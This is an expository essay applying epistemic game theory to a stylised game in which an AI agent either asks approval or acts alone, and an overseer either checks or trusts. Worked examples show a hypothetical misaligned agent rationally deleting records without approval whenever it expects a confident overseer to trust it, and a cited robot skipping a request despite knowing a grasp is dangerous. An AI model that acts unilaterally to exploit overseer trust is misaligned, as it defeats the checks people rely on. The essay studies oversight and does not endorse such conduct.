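# Rationalisable plans of an AI agent under shared beliefs about its overseer

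## The agent, the overseer and what each believes about the other

Epistemic game theory studies how the choices of rational players depend on what they believe about one another. The players are traditionally people, but computer scientists also use games to describe artificial agents. An AI agent and its overseer (the person or body that can check, correct or stop it) can naturally be treated as two players. The question is which plans the agent can rationally adopt, and which an outside observer can rule out, given what the agent and the overseer believe about each other's preferences. A plan is what the agent intends to do at each later point. In a one-step game, it is a single choice.

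The observer will seldom know exactly what either party believes. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, treat this as the interesting case, since an observer who had elicited all of a player's beliefs could work out the player's best choices without a theorem. Theorems are useful when the observer knows only that the beliefs meet certain conditions, for instance that each party thinks the other rational, and wants to know what they imply about play.

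### The checking game

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each of them, and payoffs. A strategy is a rule that says what a player does in every situation it might face. Payoffs are numbers that represent how much a player likes each outcome. Bonanno (2015) shows why they matter with a British television show in which two contestants each secretly choose "split" or "steal". If both split, each gets $50,000. If only one steals, that contestant gets $100,000 and the other gets nothing. If both steal, neither gets anything. A contestant who cares only about their own winnings never does worse by stealing. But a contestant who likes the even split best, and who would rather see the other contestant paid than nobody, does better to split whatever the other does. Until someone specifies the contestants' preferences, the show is only what Bonanno calls a game-frame, and there is no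 answer to what a rational player would do.

Likewise, a list of an AI agent's possible actions and their consequences does not determine which of those actions would be rational.

The checking game is a small constructed example with invented numbers. An agent has reached a step with consequences, such as deleting some old records. It can ask for approval or act on its own. The overseer can check the agent's work or trust it. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice.

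The agent and the overseer each have one of two preference types. A preference type is a possible set of preferences, and each player knows only its own. The agent is either aligned with the overseer's aims or misaligned, and the overseer is either busy or diligent.

| Agent's choice | Overseer's choice | Misaligned agent gets | Aligned agent gets | Busy overseer gets | Diligent overseer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
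| Ask | Check | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Ask | Trust | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Act | Check | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Act | Trust | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The misaligned agent gets its highest payoff by acting while the overseer trusts it, and its lowest by acting while the overseer checks. The aligned agent's payoff does not depend on the overseer. When the agent asks, the diligent overseer prefers to have checked, while the busy one would rather have spent the time elsewhere. The two overseers' preferences are otherwise the same.

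The overseer's payoffs depend on what the agent does, not on what it wants, so the agent's alignment matters to the overseer only as a clue to whether the agent will ask or act. Epistemic game theory treats other people's preferences in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who says that other agents' acts are facts about an uncertain world, like the weather, and that their utilities matter "only as information" that helps to predict those acts.

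The preference types are private because an overseer could hardly claim to know an AI system's payoffs when it may not even know whether the system is aligned. Bonanno (2012), in *Epistemic foundations of game theory*, accepts that a player knows its own preferences but finds it "much more demanding" to assume that it knows its opponent's, especially when the payoffs also express attitudes to risk. The payoffs in the checking game do, since the misaligned agent's 3, 1 and −1 both rank the outcomes and determine how large a chance of a check it would accept in order to act.

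The closest published model to the checking game is in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026). In Tong's model, an AI system either goes ahead or asks, a human either trusts or oversees, and the human's preferences are private. But the human cannot override a system that goes ahead without asking, whereas in the checking game a check hurts the misaligned agent only when it acts. Tong also gives both players the same payoff, so the model leaves out the conflict of interest between a misaligned agent and its overseer.

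### Beliefs, and beliefs about beliefs

A belief, in this literature, is an assignment of probabilities to whatever a player is unsure of. Given a belief about the other player's choice, each of a player's own strategies has an expected payoff, the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities:

expected payoff of s = Σ p(t) × u(s, t)

Here t ranges over the other player's strategies, p(t) is the probability the player assigns to t, and u(s, t) is the player's payoff when it chooses s and the other chooses t. A strategy with the highest expected payoff is a best response to the belief, and a player is rational if it chooses one.

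If a misaligned agent puts the chance of a check at one in four, acting gives it an expected payoff of ¾ × 3 + ¼ × (−1) = 2, against 1 from asking, so acting is its best response. If it puts the chance at three in four, acting gives ¼ × 3 + ¾ × (−1) = 0, so asking is its best response. Dekel and Siniscalchi say that a belief "justifies" a strategy that is a best response to it. Being rational in this sense does not require good goals or a sensible belief, so a misaligned agent that is wrongly certain nobody will check is still rational when it acts.

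So what the agent can rationally do depends on what it can believe about the overseer's choice, which depends on what it thinks the overseer wants and expects. Beliefs about the other player's choice (and, where preferences are private, about its preference type) are first-order beliefs. A second-order belief also covers the other player's first-order beliefs. For example, the agent has a second-order belief if it thinks the overseer expects it to ask. Third-order beliefs also cover the other player's second-order beliefs, and so on. Game theorists call the whole sequence a belief hierarchy. Following the economist John Harsanyi, they often use "type" to mean a player's preferences and belief hierarchy together. A preference type covers only the preferences, so two misaligned agents with identical payoffs have the same preference type even if they believe quite different things about their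 overseers.

A second-order belief has to specify which expectations go with which choices. Dekel and Siniscalchi show this with a coordination game, and the same is true in the checking game. Suppose the agent is certain that its overseer is busy. It thinks the overseer is equally likely to check or to trust, and equally likely to be sure that the agent will act or sure that it will ask. This isn't enough to tell whether the agent believes the overseer is rational. It does if it thinks the overseer checks when expecting it to act and trusts when expecting it to ask, because each choice is then a best response to the expectation behind it. If it pairs them the other way round, it believes the overseer is making a mistake in either case.

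Second-order beliefs can cause harm even when nobody's interests conflict. In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot has sensed that a shelf bracket is about to give way. Fetching an item at high speed is worth −840 to the team if the shelf is faulty and 430 if it is sound. The operator cannot see the sensor readings and thinks a fault is 30% likely, so the expected value of going ahead is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. Stopping is worth 0, so the operator would trust the robot to go ahead even if it asked. The robot foresees that asking would not change the operator's decision. Since asking also carries a penalty of 100, the robot goes ahead without asking, although it knows the grasp is dangerous. If the operator had taken a request as a sign of danger, and the robot had believed this, the robot would have asked and the operator would have stopped it.

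### Mutual belief and common belief

Game theorists call a belief mutual when everyone in a group holds it, even if none of them knows that the others do. *Common Knowledge* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a class in which every student has privately heard, and believes, that the instructor will be late. Each student may well think that nobody else has heard.

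Each student might also have glimpsed the message on the others' phones without anyone noticing. Each then believes that the others also believe the instructor will be late, which is mutual belief at the second level, but none of them thinks that the others know about the message on her own phone. If one student then says aloud that the instructor told her he would be late again, everyone hears it and sees that everyone else hears it. The belief now holds at every level, which makes it a common belief.

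In symbols, let E be the thing believed and let B(E) mean that every player believes it. Then:

B¹(E) = B(E), and Bᵏ(E) = B(Bᵏ⁻¹(E)) for each higher level k

Common belief in E means that B¹(E), B²(E), B³(E) and so on all hold. To believe a claim here means to give it probability 1, but the claim can itself be about a probability. For example, the agent and overseer can commonly believe that the overseer puts the chance that the agent is aligned at 90% or higher.

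The difference between mutual and common belief in rationality affects which strategies an observer can rule out. Bonanno (in the 2012 chapter) describes a situation in a game with four strategies for each player. Both players choose rationally and each believes that the other does, but neither believes that the other believes that both are choosing rationally. One of them plays a strategy that common belief in rationality would exclude, by repeatedly deleting strategies that no belief about the remaining ones can justify. An observer who had checked only that each player was rational and believed the other rational would be wrong to rule that strategy out.

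All of this uses belief where older work often uses knowledge, which must be true. For belief, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replaces that requirement with a weaker one, that a player does not believe contradictions. It keeps the other logical properties of knowledge, such as that a player who believes something also believes that it believes it. Belief is the better choice because players act on false beliefs just as they act on true ones. In an example from the encyclopedia's *Notes to Common Knowledge*, a cook tells a group of diners that at least one of them has sauce on their face, and none of them can see their own. If the cook is lying and the diners believe the cook, each sees only clean faces, concludes that their own is messy, and wipes it. A theory restricted to knowledge would also leave out a misaligned agent whose overseer is certain that it is aligned, which is one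 of the cases an overseer has most reason to worry about.

### Treating an AI system as a player

When we treat an AI system as a player, we assume that it behaves as if it had beliefs and preferences, meaning that some set of probabilities and payoffs predicts its choices well. The system need not be conscious, and nothing inside it need resemble a human belief.

The assumption would be empty if an observer could choose the preferences freely. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out that if a system's payoffs may change with every description of a case, any behaviour counts as rational. They therefore let payoffs depend only on the action and the true state of the world, and derive tests from that. They asked language models how likely a patient was to have a given condition, and in a separate conversation asked for a clinical decision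 about the same patient. If the reported probability is the belief behind the decision, the decision should add no information about the true diagnosis beyond that probability. But the decisions did add information, so the models' choices drew on information that their reports left out. For the strongest models the discrepancy was small.

Smolin and Wilder (2026) test the as-if reading more directly in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of deception, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked nine models 16 questions about each case, some requiring a probability and others a decision. From some of a model's answers about a case, they inferred a single number between 0 and 1, its supposed degree of belief, and used that number to predict the other answers.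 For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Weaker models' answers also changed with the wording, and these models often required a higher probability before acting when the same decision was framed as a bet, an effect largely absent in the strongest models.

Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether these are "really" beliefs, and predicting an agent's choices doesn't require one. The fit improves with capability, which is encouraging because oversight matters most for capable agents. But their cases are one-off decisions about a yes-or-no fact. Neither study measures what a model believes about someone else's beliefs, or tries to establish what goals it has when nobody has given it any. An analysis of an agent reasoning about its overseer still has to assume both.

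It is also unclear whether the player in the checking game is a model or a single run of it. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about the same case several times from scratch, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers was associated with differences in the preceding reasoning. Two runs of one model can therefore enter the same game with different beliefs, so the "agent" is better understood as a single run than as the model.

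## Rationalisable strategies and common belief in rationality

Two runs of the same model can hold different beliefs about the overseer, so an observer cannot predict the agent's choice by working out the best response to one belief. But the observer can rule out any choice that is not a best response to some belief a rational player could hold about another rational player. The economists Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently worked out which choices remain and called them rationalisable.

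Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, asked what the players' rationality and information imply about the outcome of a game. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, assumed that each player treats the other's choice as an uncertain event and that it is common knowledge that all the players are rational. These assumptions limit what a player can expect of the other. An agent that expects the overseer to trust it must be able to name a belief under which trust is the overseer's best response. That belief is about the agent, so the agent must also be able to explain why the overseer would hold it about a rational agent, and so on. A strategy is rationalisable if this chain of explanations can continue indefinitely.

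In the checking game, suppose it is common knowledge that the agent is misaligned and the overseer is busy. If the agent believes the overseer will check with probability q, its expected payoff is 3(1 − q) − q = 3 − 4q from acting and 1 from asking. Acting is therefore a best response when q is at most ½, and asking is a best response when q is at least ½. If the overseer believes the agent will act with probability p, its expected payoff is 2(1 − p) from trusting and 1 from checking. Trusting is therefore a best response when p is at most ½, and checking is a best response when p is at least ½.

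A misaligned agent can now justify acting:

1. It expects the overseer to trust it.
2. The overseer would trust it if the overseer expected it to ask.
3. The overseer would expect it to ask if the overseer thought the agent feared a check.
4. The agent would fear a check if it thought the overseer expected it to act.

The last step returns to the agent acting, which the first step already explains, so the chain can repeat forever. The loop contains all four choices and can start at any of them, so all four are rationalisable. Bernheim uses a similar loop, but warns that such definite expectations are unrealistic and serve only to make the idea easy to follow. Players will usually be unsure what to expect, and uncertain beliefs can justify a choice just as well.

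### Removing strategies in rounds

Searching for endless chains is awkward in larger games, but there is a mechanical procedure that finds the same strategies. Start with all the strategies in the game, delete every one that is a best response to no belief about the other player, and repeat with what is left. Let Aₖ be the agent's strategies after k rounds and Oₖ the overseer's, with A₀ and O₀ containing everything the game allows. Then:

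Aₖ₊₁ = {s in Aₖ : s is a best response to some belief p with p(Oₖ) = 1}

Oₖ₊₁ = {t in Oₖ : t is a best response to some belief q with q(Aₖ) = 1}

Here p(Oₖ) is the total probability that the agent's belief p assigns to the overseer's remaining strategies, and q(Aₖ) is the total probability that the overseer's belief q assigns to the agent's remaining strategies. The rationalisable strategies are those that survive every round. With finitely many strategies, the procedure stops after finitely many rounds, and each player always has at least one strategy left because every belief has at least one best response.

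Bernheim's procedure compares a strategy with every strategy in the original game, while Pearce's compares it only with those that remain. Apt shows in *The Many Faces of Rationalizability* that this difference can matter when there are infinitely many strategies. For example, two firms each name a price above 0 and up to 100, and the cheaper one gets all the customers. If a firm expects its rival to charge more than 50, its best price is 50. If it expects 50 or less, it has no best price, because it can always do better by undercutting the rival by a smaller amount. Only 50 survives the first round. Pearce's version stops there, but in Bernheim's, 49 is a better reply to 50 than 50 is, so no price survives. The two versions agree whenever every belief has a best response, as in both games used here.

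Nobody could test every possible belief one by one, and a lemma about dominance makes it unnecessary. A mixed strategy m picks each of a player's strategies s with a fixed probability m(s), so its payoff against t is an average:

u(m, t) = Σ m(s) × u(s, t)

A pure or mixed strategy m strictly dominates s if u(m, t) > u(s, t) for every remaining strategy t of the other player. According to the lemma, a strategy is not a best response to any belief exactly when some pure or mixed strategy strictly dominates it.

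The words "or mixed" matter because a mixed strategy can strictly dominate a plan that no pure strategy dominates. Suppose the misaligned agent could also delete half of the records without asking, for half the gain or half the loss, so that it gets 1½ if the overseer trusts it and −½ if the overseer checks. This half-measure does better than asking against trust, and better than acting against a check, so neither strictly dominates it. But a coin toss between asking and acting does better than the half-measure in both cases, with an average of 2 against trust and 0 against a check. Under any belief about the overseer, the coin toss therefore has a higher expected payoff than the half-measure, and so does at least one of asking and acting. No belief justifies the half-measure, even if the agent never tosses a coin.

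The same reasoning proves one half of the lemma in general. For the other half, suppose that s is a best response to no belief. Then under every belief some strategy does better than s, though it might be a different strategy each time. Write u(m, p) for the expected payoff of m under the belief p. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem:

max over m of min over p [u(m, p) − u(s, p)] = min over p of max over m [u(m, p) − u(s, p)]

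The right-hand side is positive, because s has a better alternative under every belief. The left-hand side is therefore positive too, so a single m does better than s under every belief, including certainty that the other player will choose any particular t. This means that m strictly dominates s. The argument assumes that a player's belief about the other stays the same whichever of its own strategies it is considering, which is doubtful if the overseer can predict what the agent will do.

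With three or more players, which strategies are rationalisable also depends on whether a player may believe that the others' choices are correlated. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ann chooses u or d, Bob chooses l or r, and Charles chooses x, y or z. Charles gets 3 from x if Ann plays u, and 3 from z if she plays d. He gets 2 from y if the others play u and l, or d and r. Otherwise he gets nothing. If he thinks those two combinations are equally likely and no other is possible, his expected payoff is 2 from y and 1½ from x or z. But if he thinks Ann and Bob choose independently, y is never his best choice. If α is the probability he assigns to Ann's more likely choice, then x or z, whichever matches that choice, gives him an expected 3α, while y gives at most 2α.

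Bernheim and Pearce originally required each player to treat the other players' choices as independent, but with more than two players the dominance lemma needs beliefs that allow correlation. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, regard independence as appropriate when the players sit in separate rooms, as in a laboratory, and correlation as appropriate when they might coordinate through signals outside the model. An agent with two overseers who read the same logs would have good reason to expect their choices to be correlated. With one agent and one overseer, the same strategies are rationalisable under either assumption.

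### Two rounds in a larger checking game

The procedure removes no options in the original checking game. To show how it works, we add a third option for each player, stalling for the agent and a full audit for the overseer. Stalling gives the agent 0 whatever the overseer does. An audit catches an agent that acts, just as a check does, but it takes so many resources that it is worthwhile only if the agent is stalling. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

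| | Check | Trust | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 0 |
| Act | −1, 1 | 3, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Stall | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 3 |

Asking gives the agent 1 in every column, so it strictly dominates stalling, which is eliminated in the first round. Auditing survives that round because it is the best response to stalling. Without stalling, auditing gives the overseer 0 against either of the agent's remaining choices, while checking gives 1, so auditing is eliminated in the second round. The original checking game remains, and the procedure stops.

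The first removal requires only that the agent be rational. The second requires that the overseer be rational and also believe that the agent is. An overseer who suspects a malfunction and thinks the agent equally likely to stall or to act expects 1½ from an audit, 1 from a check and ½ from trust. It is rational for this overseer to audit. So an observer who knows only that both players are rational can rule out stalling but not auditing.

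Also deleting weakly dominated strategies, meaning those that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse, can undermine the reasoning behind the deletion. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a game from the economist Larry Samuelson, which also works with an agent and an overseer. Asking always gives the agent 1. Acting gives it 1 if the overseer trusts it and 0 if the overseer checks. The overseer gets 1 for trusting an agent that asks or checking one that acts, and otherwise 0. Acting is weakly dominated, so suppose the overseer rules it out and decides to trust. If the agent is certain of this, it does as well by acting as by asking, and the overseer no longer has a reason to rule acting out. Weak dominance counts against acting only if the agent allows for some chance of a check, and certainty that the overseer will trust it removes that chance. Strict dominance avoids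 this problem because a strategy that does worse than another against every option the other player has still does worse after some of those options are deleted. For the same reason, the order of deletion makes no difference in a finite game.

### What common belief in rationality implies

The result that connects this procedure to the players' beliefs is sometimes called the fundamental theorem of epistemic game theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits it to Brandenburger and Dekel and to the economists Tommy Tan and Sérgio Werlang (1988). It has two parts:

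- If the players are rational and commonly believe that they are, each of them chooses a strategy that survives the procedure.
- For every surviving strategy, there is a situation in which a player chooses it while all the players are rational and commonly believe that they are.

The first part follows round by round. A rational agent chooses a best response to some belief, so its choice survives the first round. If it also believes that the overseer is rational, it gives probability 1 to overseer choices that survive the first round. Its own choice is then a best response to a belief about those choices, so it survives the second round. If the agent also believes that the overseer believes the agent is rational, its choice survives the third. Common belief in rationality includes the belief needed for each further round, so the agent's choice survives every round.

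The second part can be proved by constructing, for each surviving strategy, a version of the player who chooses it. Since the procedure has stopped, each surviving strategy is a best response to some belief about the other player's surviving strategies. The version who chooses the strategy holds that belief, and expects each of the other player's strategies to come from the version of the other player who chooses it. Every version is then rational and certain that it faces a rational version of the other player. Since the construction contains no irrational versions, the players commonly believe that they are rational.

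For the checking game this takes four versions, two of the agent and two of the overseer. One agent asks because it is certain the overseer will check, and the other acts because it is certain the overseer will trust it. One overseer checks because it is certain the agent will act, and the other trusts because it is certain the agent will ask. Either agent may meet either overseer, and in each of the four pairings exactly one side is wrong about the other. When the agent that acts meets the overseer that trusts, the overseer is wrong and gets 0, its worst payoff. Common belief in rationality therefore does not protect a busy overseer from a misaligned agent, even when the overseer knows that the agent is misaligned.

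The theorem also requires the players to be rational, not just to believe that they are. A malfunctioning agent can still stall even if both sides believe it is rational. But the standard of rationality can be weaker. Apt (2007), in *Epistemic Analysis of Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets*, proves a version in which each player may have its own standard for choosing, provided that a choice which meets the standard when the other player has few options still meets it when the other has more. One such standard is to avoid any choice that another single choice strictly dominates. An agent that met only this standard could still delete half of the records, because only a mixture of other choices dominates that option. The weaker standard is useful for AI agents because an observer may have evidence that an agent avoids obviously bad choices but not that it maximises anything.

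The agent also doesn't need beliefs about its own beliefs. Ding, Holliday and Zhang (2019), in *When Do Introspection Axioms Matter for Multi-Agent Epistemic Reasoning?*, show that conditions on what each player believes about the others are enough to ensure rationalisable play. The agent still has to consider what the overseer thinks the agent believes.

### The comparison with Nash equilibrium

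Most applications of game theory make a narrower prediction, a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the other's actual strategy. In the checking game, no pair of definite choices meets this condition. The overseer would rather trust if the agent asks and check if the agent acts, while the agent would rather act if the overseer trusts and ask if the overseer checks. The only equilibrium is mixed. Each player chooses each of their two options with probability ½, which leaves the other player indifferent between their own options.

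On a now common reading, the probabilities in a mixed equilibrium describe what each player believes the other will do. This avoids the odd implication that a misaligned agent tosses a coin to decide whether to delete records. The agent thinks a check is 50% likely, the overseer thinks it 50% likely that the agent will act, and each makes a definite choice. The equilibrium restricts the players' beliefs, but it doesn't exclude any of the four choices either, because each is a best response to a fifty-fifty belief.

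Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger (1995) set out the best-known conditions under which players hold equilibrium beliefs. With two players who know each other's payoffs, it is enough that each is rational, knows that the other is rational, and knows the other's conjecture, meaning the probabilities the other gives to its possible choices. In the checking game, suppose the overseer thought the agent more likely to act than to ask. The agent would know this and be certain of a check. The overseer would know that too and be certain that the agent would ask, which contradicts the original assumption. If the overseer instead thought the agent more likely to ask, the agent would be certain of trust, and the overseer would be certain that the agent would act, which is also a contradiction. The overseer must therefore think the two equally likely, and the same argument applies to the agent's belief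 about the overseer. With three or more players, the conditions are stronger, and the standard result also requires a common prior, a single probability distribution from which all the players' beliefs derive once each has taken its own information into account.

So a Nash equilibrium depends on correct beliefs about the other player. Common belief in rationality doesn't guarantee such beliefs, and players can hold them without it. In an example from the encyclopedia, two players each correctly predict the other's choice and play an equilibrium, even though one of them thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is choosing irrationally.

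In *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs*, Halpern and Moses give all players the same rule, which is to choose a strategy if they believe that no other would do better. When the players have a common prior in which their choices are independent, the rule leads to a Nash equilibrium. When each player has their own prior, it leads to the rationalisable strategies.

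A newly deployed AI agent may not share a prior with its overseer or know what the overseer expects of it. Bernheim considers several ways in which players might come to hold equilibrium beliefs, but none fits this case well. One is an agreement beforehand. The overseer could announce that it will check half the time, but a busy overseer would rather trust than check an agent it expects to ask, so the agent may doubt the announcement. If the agent believes the announcement, it is indifferent between asking and acting, and the overseer has learned nothing about which the agent will choose.

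Another way is for one outcome to stand out to everyone. In an example Bernheim takes from the economist Thomas Schelling, two people have to meet in New York without having arranged a place. Two natives would go to Grand Central Station, and two tourists would go to the Empire State Building. A native who has to meet a tourist has no obvious place to go, even if each knows the other's habits. A language model and a human overseer may be in the same position, since what stands out to one need not stand out to the other.

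The remaining possible source of correct beliefs is experience. Bernheim denies that repeating a game must lead players to its equilibrium, because players who know that they will meet again are playing a larger game. The encyclopedia gives more support to the idea that a shared history or culture can produce correct beliefs, particularly in coordination games, where both players gain by being predictable. Neither player gains by being predictable in the checking game. The agent does best by acting when the overseer expects it to ask, and the overseer does best by trusting when the agent expects a check. After thousands of similar runs, both sides might use logs to form fairly accurate beliefs about how often agents act and how often overseers check. A new agent and its overseer have no such record, and I see no other obvious source for the knowledge that the equilibrium requires.

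Rationalisability often predicts little. In the checking game it excludes no strategies, so an observer who relied on it would learn nothing about what the agent will do. Bernheim concedes that games often have a great many rationalisable strategies and calls this a rather severe problem in practice. But rationality alone gives no grounds for discarding any of them. A sharper prediction requires a further hypothesis about what the players expect. Bernheim treats Nash equilibrium as one such hypothesis, to be judged on its plausibility in each game. Players may even prefer to avoid the equilibrium. In Bernheim's example, the only equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 3, but if both avoid their equilibrium strategies and are equally good at outguessing each other, each can expect 3.5.

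The reply doesn't sharpen the prediction, but it implies that an observer could do so with evidence about the players' beliefs, such as a shared belief that the agent is probably aligned. Without that evidence, a busy overseer has little reason to rely on the equilibrium. The overseer's expected payoff in equilibrium is 1, and checking guarantees it 1. If it trusts the agent because an equilibrium calculation makes trusting and checking look equally good, and the agent acts, it gets 0.

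## Adding shared beliefs about preferences

The basic deletion procedure can't use evidence that the agent is probably aligned, because it tracks choices but not the preference type of the agent making them. The procedure in *Rationalization and Incomplete Information* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2003) deletes pairs, each consisting of a preference type and a choice, so it can rule out that an aligned agent acts without ruling out that a misaligned one does.

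An analyst can also limit what the players may believe. Such a limit is called a belief restriction, for instance that the overseer thinks the agent is more likely than not to be aligned. Δ stands for all the restrictions in force, and the pairs that survive are called Δ-rationalisable. Some recent work, including Liu's *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability* (2024), calls this "directed rationalizability" because the restrictions direct the procedure towards some of the outcomes it would otherwise allow.

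The players need only have common belief that the restriction holds. They need not agree on the exact probability that the agent is aligned. The overseer might think it is 60% or 95%, and the agent might not know which.

### The procedure and its theorem

In a one-step game, the agent's belief p now covers the overseer's preference type as well as its choice. Write p(τ, t) for the probability that the overseer has preference type τ and chooses t. For an agent of preference type θ, the expected payoff of a choice s is:

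Σ p(τ, t) × u_θ(s, t)

Let Δ_θ be the set of beliefs that the restrictions permit for preference type θ. The procedure has three steps:

1. Start with every pair of a preference type and a choice, for both players.
2. Keep a pair only if the choice is a best response, for that preference type, to some permitted belief that gives probability 1 to the other player's remaining pairs.
3. Repeat until a round removes nothing.

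If Aₙ and Oₙ are the agent's and the overseer's remaining pairs after n rounds, the rule for the agent is:

Aₙ₊₁ = {(θ, s) in Aₙ : s is a best response for θ to some p in Δ_θ with p(Oₙ) = 1}

The same rule applies to the overseer, with the roles exchanged. A restriction on preferences gives the likelihood of each kind of opponent, and the surviving pairs show what each kind might do. Together they can limit what a player expects the other to do, though neither can alone.

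Restrictions may also concern behaviour directly. In one of Battigalli and Siniscalchi's examples, all bidders in an auction are certain that any bid above the lowest possible valuation has some chance of winning.

The theorem that justifies the procedure is in Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2007), *Interactive epistemology in games with payoff uncertainty*. For one-step games, it says that a pair survives every round exactly when a player with those preferences could make that choice while:

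- both players are rational and hold permitted beliefs, and
- they commonly believe that both are rational and hold permitted beliefs.

The proof resembles the one for ordinary rationalisability, except that the restrictions are now assumed along with rationality at every level, so an agent that believes the overseer is rational also believes that the overseer's own belief is permitted. The theorem assumes that each set of permitted beliefs includes its limits. This excludes "more than one half", but "at least 51%" meets the assumption and gives the same results in the cases below. For games with several moves, the procedure has two versions, which differ in how players react to surprises.

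Some restrictions eliminate every choice. Suppose the players commonly believe that the overseer is busy, that the overseer is certain the agent will ask (perhaps because no agent has ever failed to), and that the overseer assigns at least a 10% probability to the agent being misaligned. An overseer that is certain the agent will ask prefers to trust it, so the first round eliminates checking. A misaligned agent is then certain of trust and prefers to act, so the second round eliminates asking for that preference type. In the third round, the overseer must still be certain that the agent will ask, while assigning at least 10% to a misaligned agent, which can now only act. No belief satisfies both conditions, so the busy overseer has no surviving choice.

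The overseer would still act in this case. The empty result means only that rationality, the restrictions and common belief in both cannot all hold. The 2003 article has a similar example in a game with several moves, where the procedure starts from the outcome of a well-known equilibrium and reaches a contradiction in the fourth round.

In a finite game, restrictions that concern only preference types never clash in this way. If every preference type still has a surviving choice, a player can take any permitted probabilities for the other player's preference types and pair each type with one of its surviving choices. The resulting belief is permitted and has at least one best response, so at least one choice survives the next round.

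### Four cases of the checking game

In the checking game, the first round eliminates two pairs under any restrictions. It eliminates acting for an aligned agent, which gets 1 from asking and 0 from acting. It also eliminates trusting for a diligent overseer, which does better by checking, whatever the agent does. That leaves the choices of the misaligned agent and the busy overseer. As before, acting is a best response for the misaligned agent when it thinks a check is at most 50% likely, and trusting is a best response for the busy overseer when it thinks the agent is at most 50% likely to act.

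With no restrictions, asking and acting both survive for the misaligned agent. It can ask because it expects the overseer to be diligent and check. It can also act because it expects the overseer to be busy and to trust it, believing it is aligned. When everyone knew that the agent was misaligned and the overseer busy, the reasons for each choice had to form an endless loop. Here the reasons end with a diligent overseer or an aligned agent, each of which has a choice that is best whatever the other does.

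Now suppose the players commonly believe that the agent gives a diligent overseer a probability above one half. Acting survives the first round, since the restriction doesn't limit what the agent can believe a diligent overseer will do. But that round shows that a diligent overseer will check, so in the second round the agent must think a check more than 50% likely. Acting then gives it less than asking, so only asking survives. If it puts the chance of a diligent overseer at 60%, for example, acting gives it at most 3 − 4 × 0.6 = 0.6, while asking gives it 1.

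A busy overseer can work this out too. Both preference types of the agent ask, so in the third round the overseer trusts the agent and gets a payoff of 2. It benefits because the agent fears that its overseer might be a more careful one.

In the third case, everyone knows that the overseer is busy, and the players commonly believe that the overseer thinks the agent is more likely than not to be aligned. An aligned agent asks, so the overseer must think the agent is less than 50% likely to act, and it therefore trusts the agent. If it thinks the agent is 90% likely to be aligned, for example, trusting gives it at least 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, while checking gives it 1. A misaligned agent expects to be trusted, so it expects 3 from acting and 1 from asking. Acting is therefore its only rationalisable choice.

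The overseer need not have made a mistake. If nine in ten agents really are aligned, trusting all of them gives the overseer an average of 1.8, more than it could get by checking. It gets 0 from the tenth agent because that agent knows how confident the overseer is.

In the last case, the overseer is still busy but thinks the agent is probably misaligned, and this too is a common belief. Both choices survive again. An overseer that puts the chance of misalignment at 80% checks if it expects a misaligned agent to act, and trusts if it expects a misaligned agent to ask for fear of a check. The misaligned agent can therefore expect either response, and each of its choices is best against one of them. Making the overseer certain of misalignment doesn't eliminate either choice, since that gives the game in which everyone knows that the agent is misaligned.

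Shared confidence in alignment therefore determines what the misaligned agent does, but shared suspicion does not, because an aligned agent has only one rational choice and a misaligned agent has two. An overseer that is confident of alignment can infer that the agent will probably ask, while one that suspects misalignment still has to guess whether the agent expects a check.

The asymmetry depends on the payoffs. In the original game, suspicion leaves the misaligned agent's choice open because a check deters it. If the misaligned agent got 2 instead of −1 when it acted and the overseer checked, it would act whatever it expected the overseer to do. A busy overseer that thought the agent was probably misaligned would then check, so suspicion would leave no choice open, just as confidence does.

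### Bayesian equilibrium and the common prior

Economists usually analyse games with private preferences by a method John Harsanyi introduced in the late 1960s. The analyst lists each player's possible types, with a type now covering beliefs as well as preferences, and specifies the probability each type assigns to each type of the other player. In a Bayesian equilibrium, every type's choice is a best response given those probabilities and the choices of the other player's types. Most applications also assume a common prior, so differences in belief come only from differences in information.

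The simplest model of the suspicious overseer has one version of each preference type, and the overseer thinks the agent is 80% likely to be misaligned. For the same reason as before, no equilibrium has the misaligned agent and the busy overseer each making a definite choice. In the mixed equilibrium, the misaligned agent acts with probability ⅝, so the overall chance of acting is 0.8 × ⅝ = ½. The overseer checks half the time. Both choices remain possible for the misaligned agent, and the model also predicts how often it makes each.

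That extra precision comes from the small number of types. In the 2003 article, Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove that in a one-step game the Δ-rationalisable pairs are exactly those that occur in some Bayesian equilibrium consistent with the restrictions, provided that the analyst may add types freely and need not give them a common prior. (They assume that at least one choice survives for every preference type.)

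For the suspicious overseer, the proof amounts to adding a second version of each undecided player:

| Version | Belief | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned agent, first version | Certain of the busy overseer that checks | Ask |
| Misaligned agent, second version | Certain of the busy overseer that trusts | Act |
| Busy overseer, first version | 80% on the misaligned agent that acts, 20% on the aligned agent | Check |
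| Busy overseer, second version | 80% on the misaligned agent that asks, 20% on the aligned agent | Trust |

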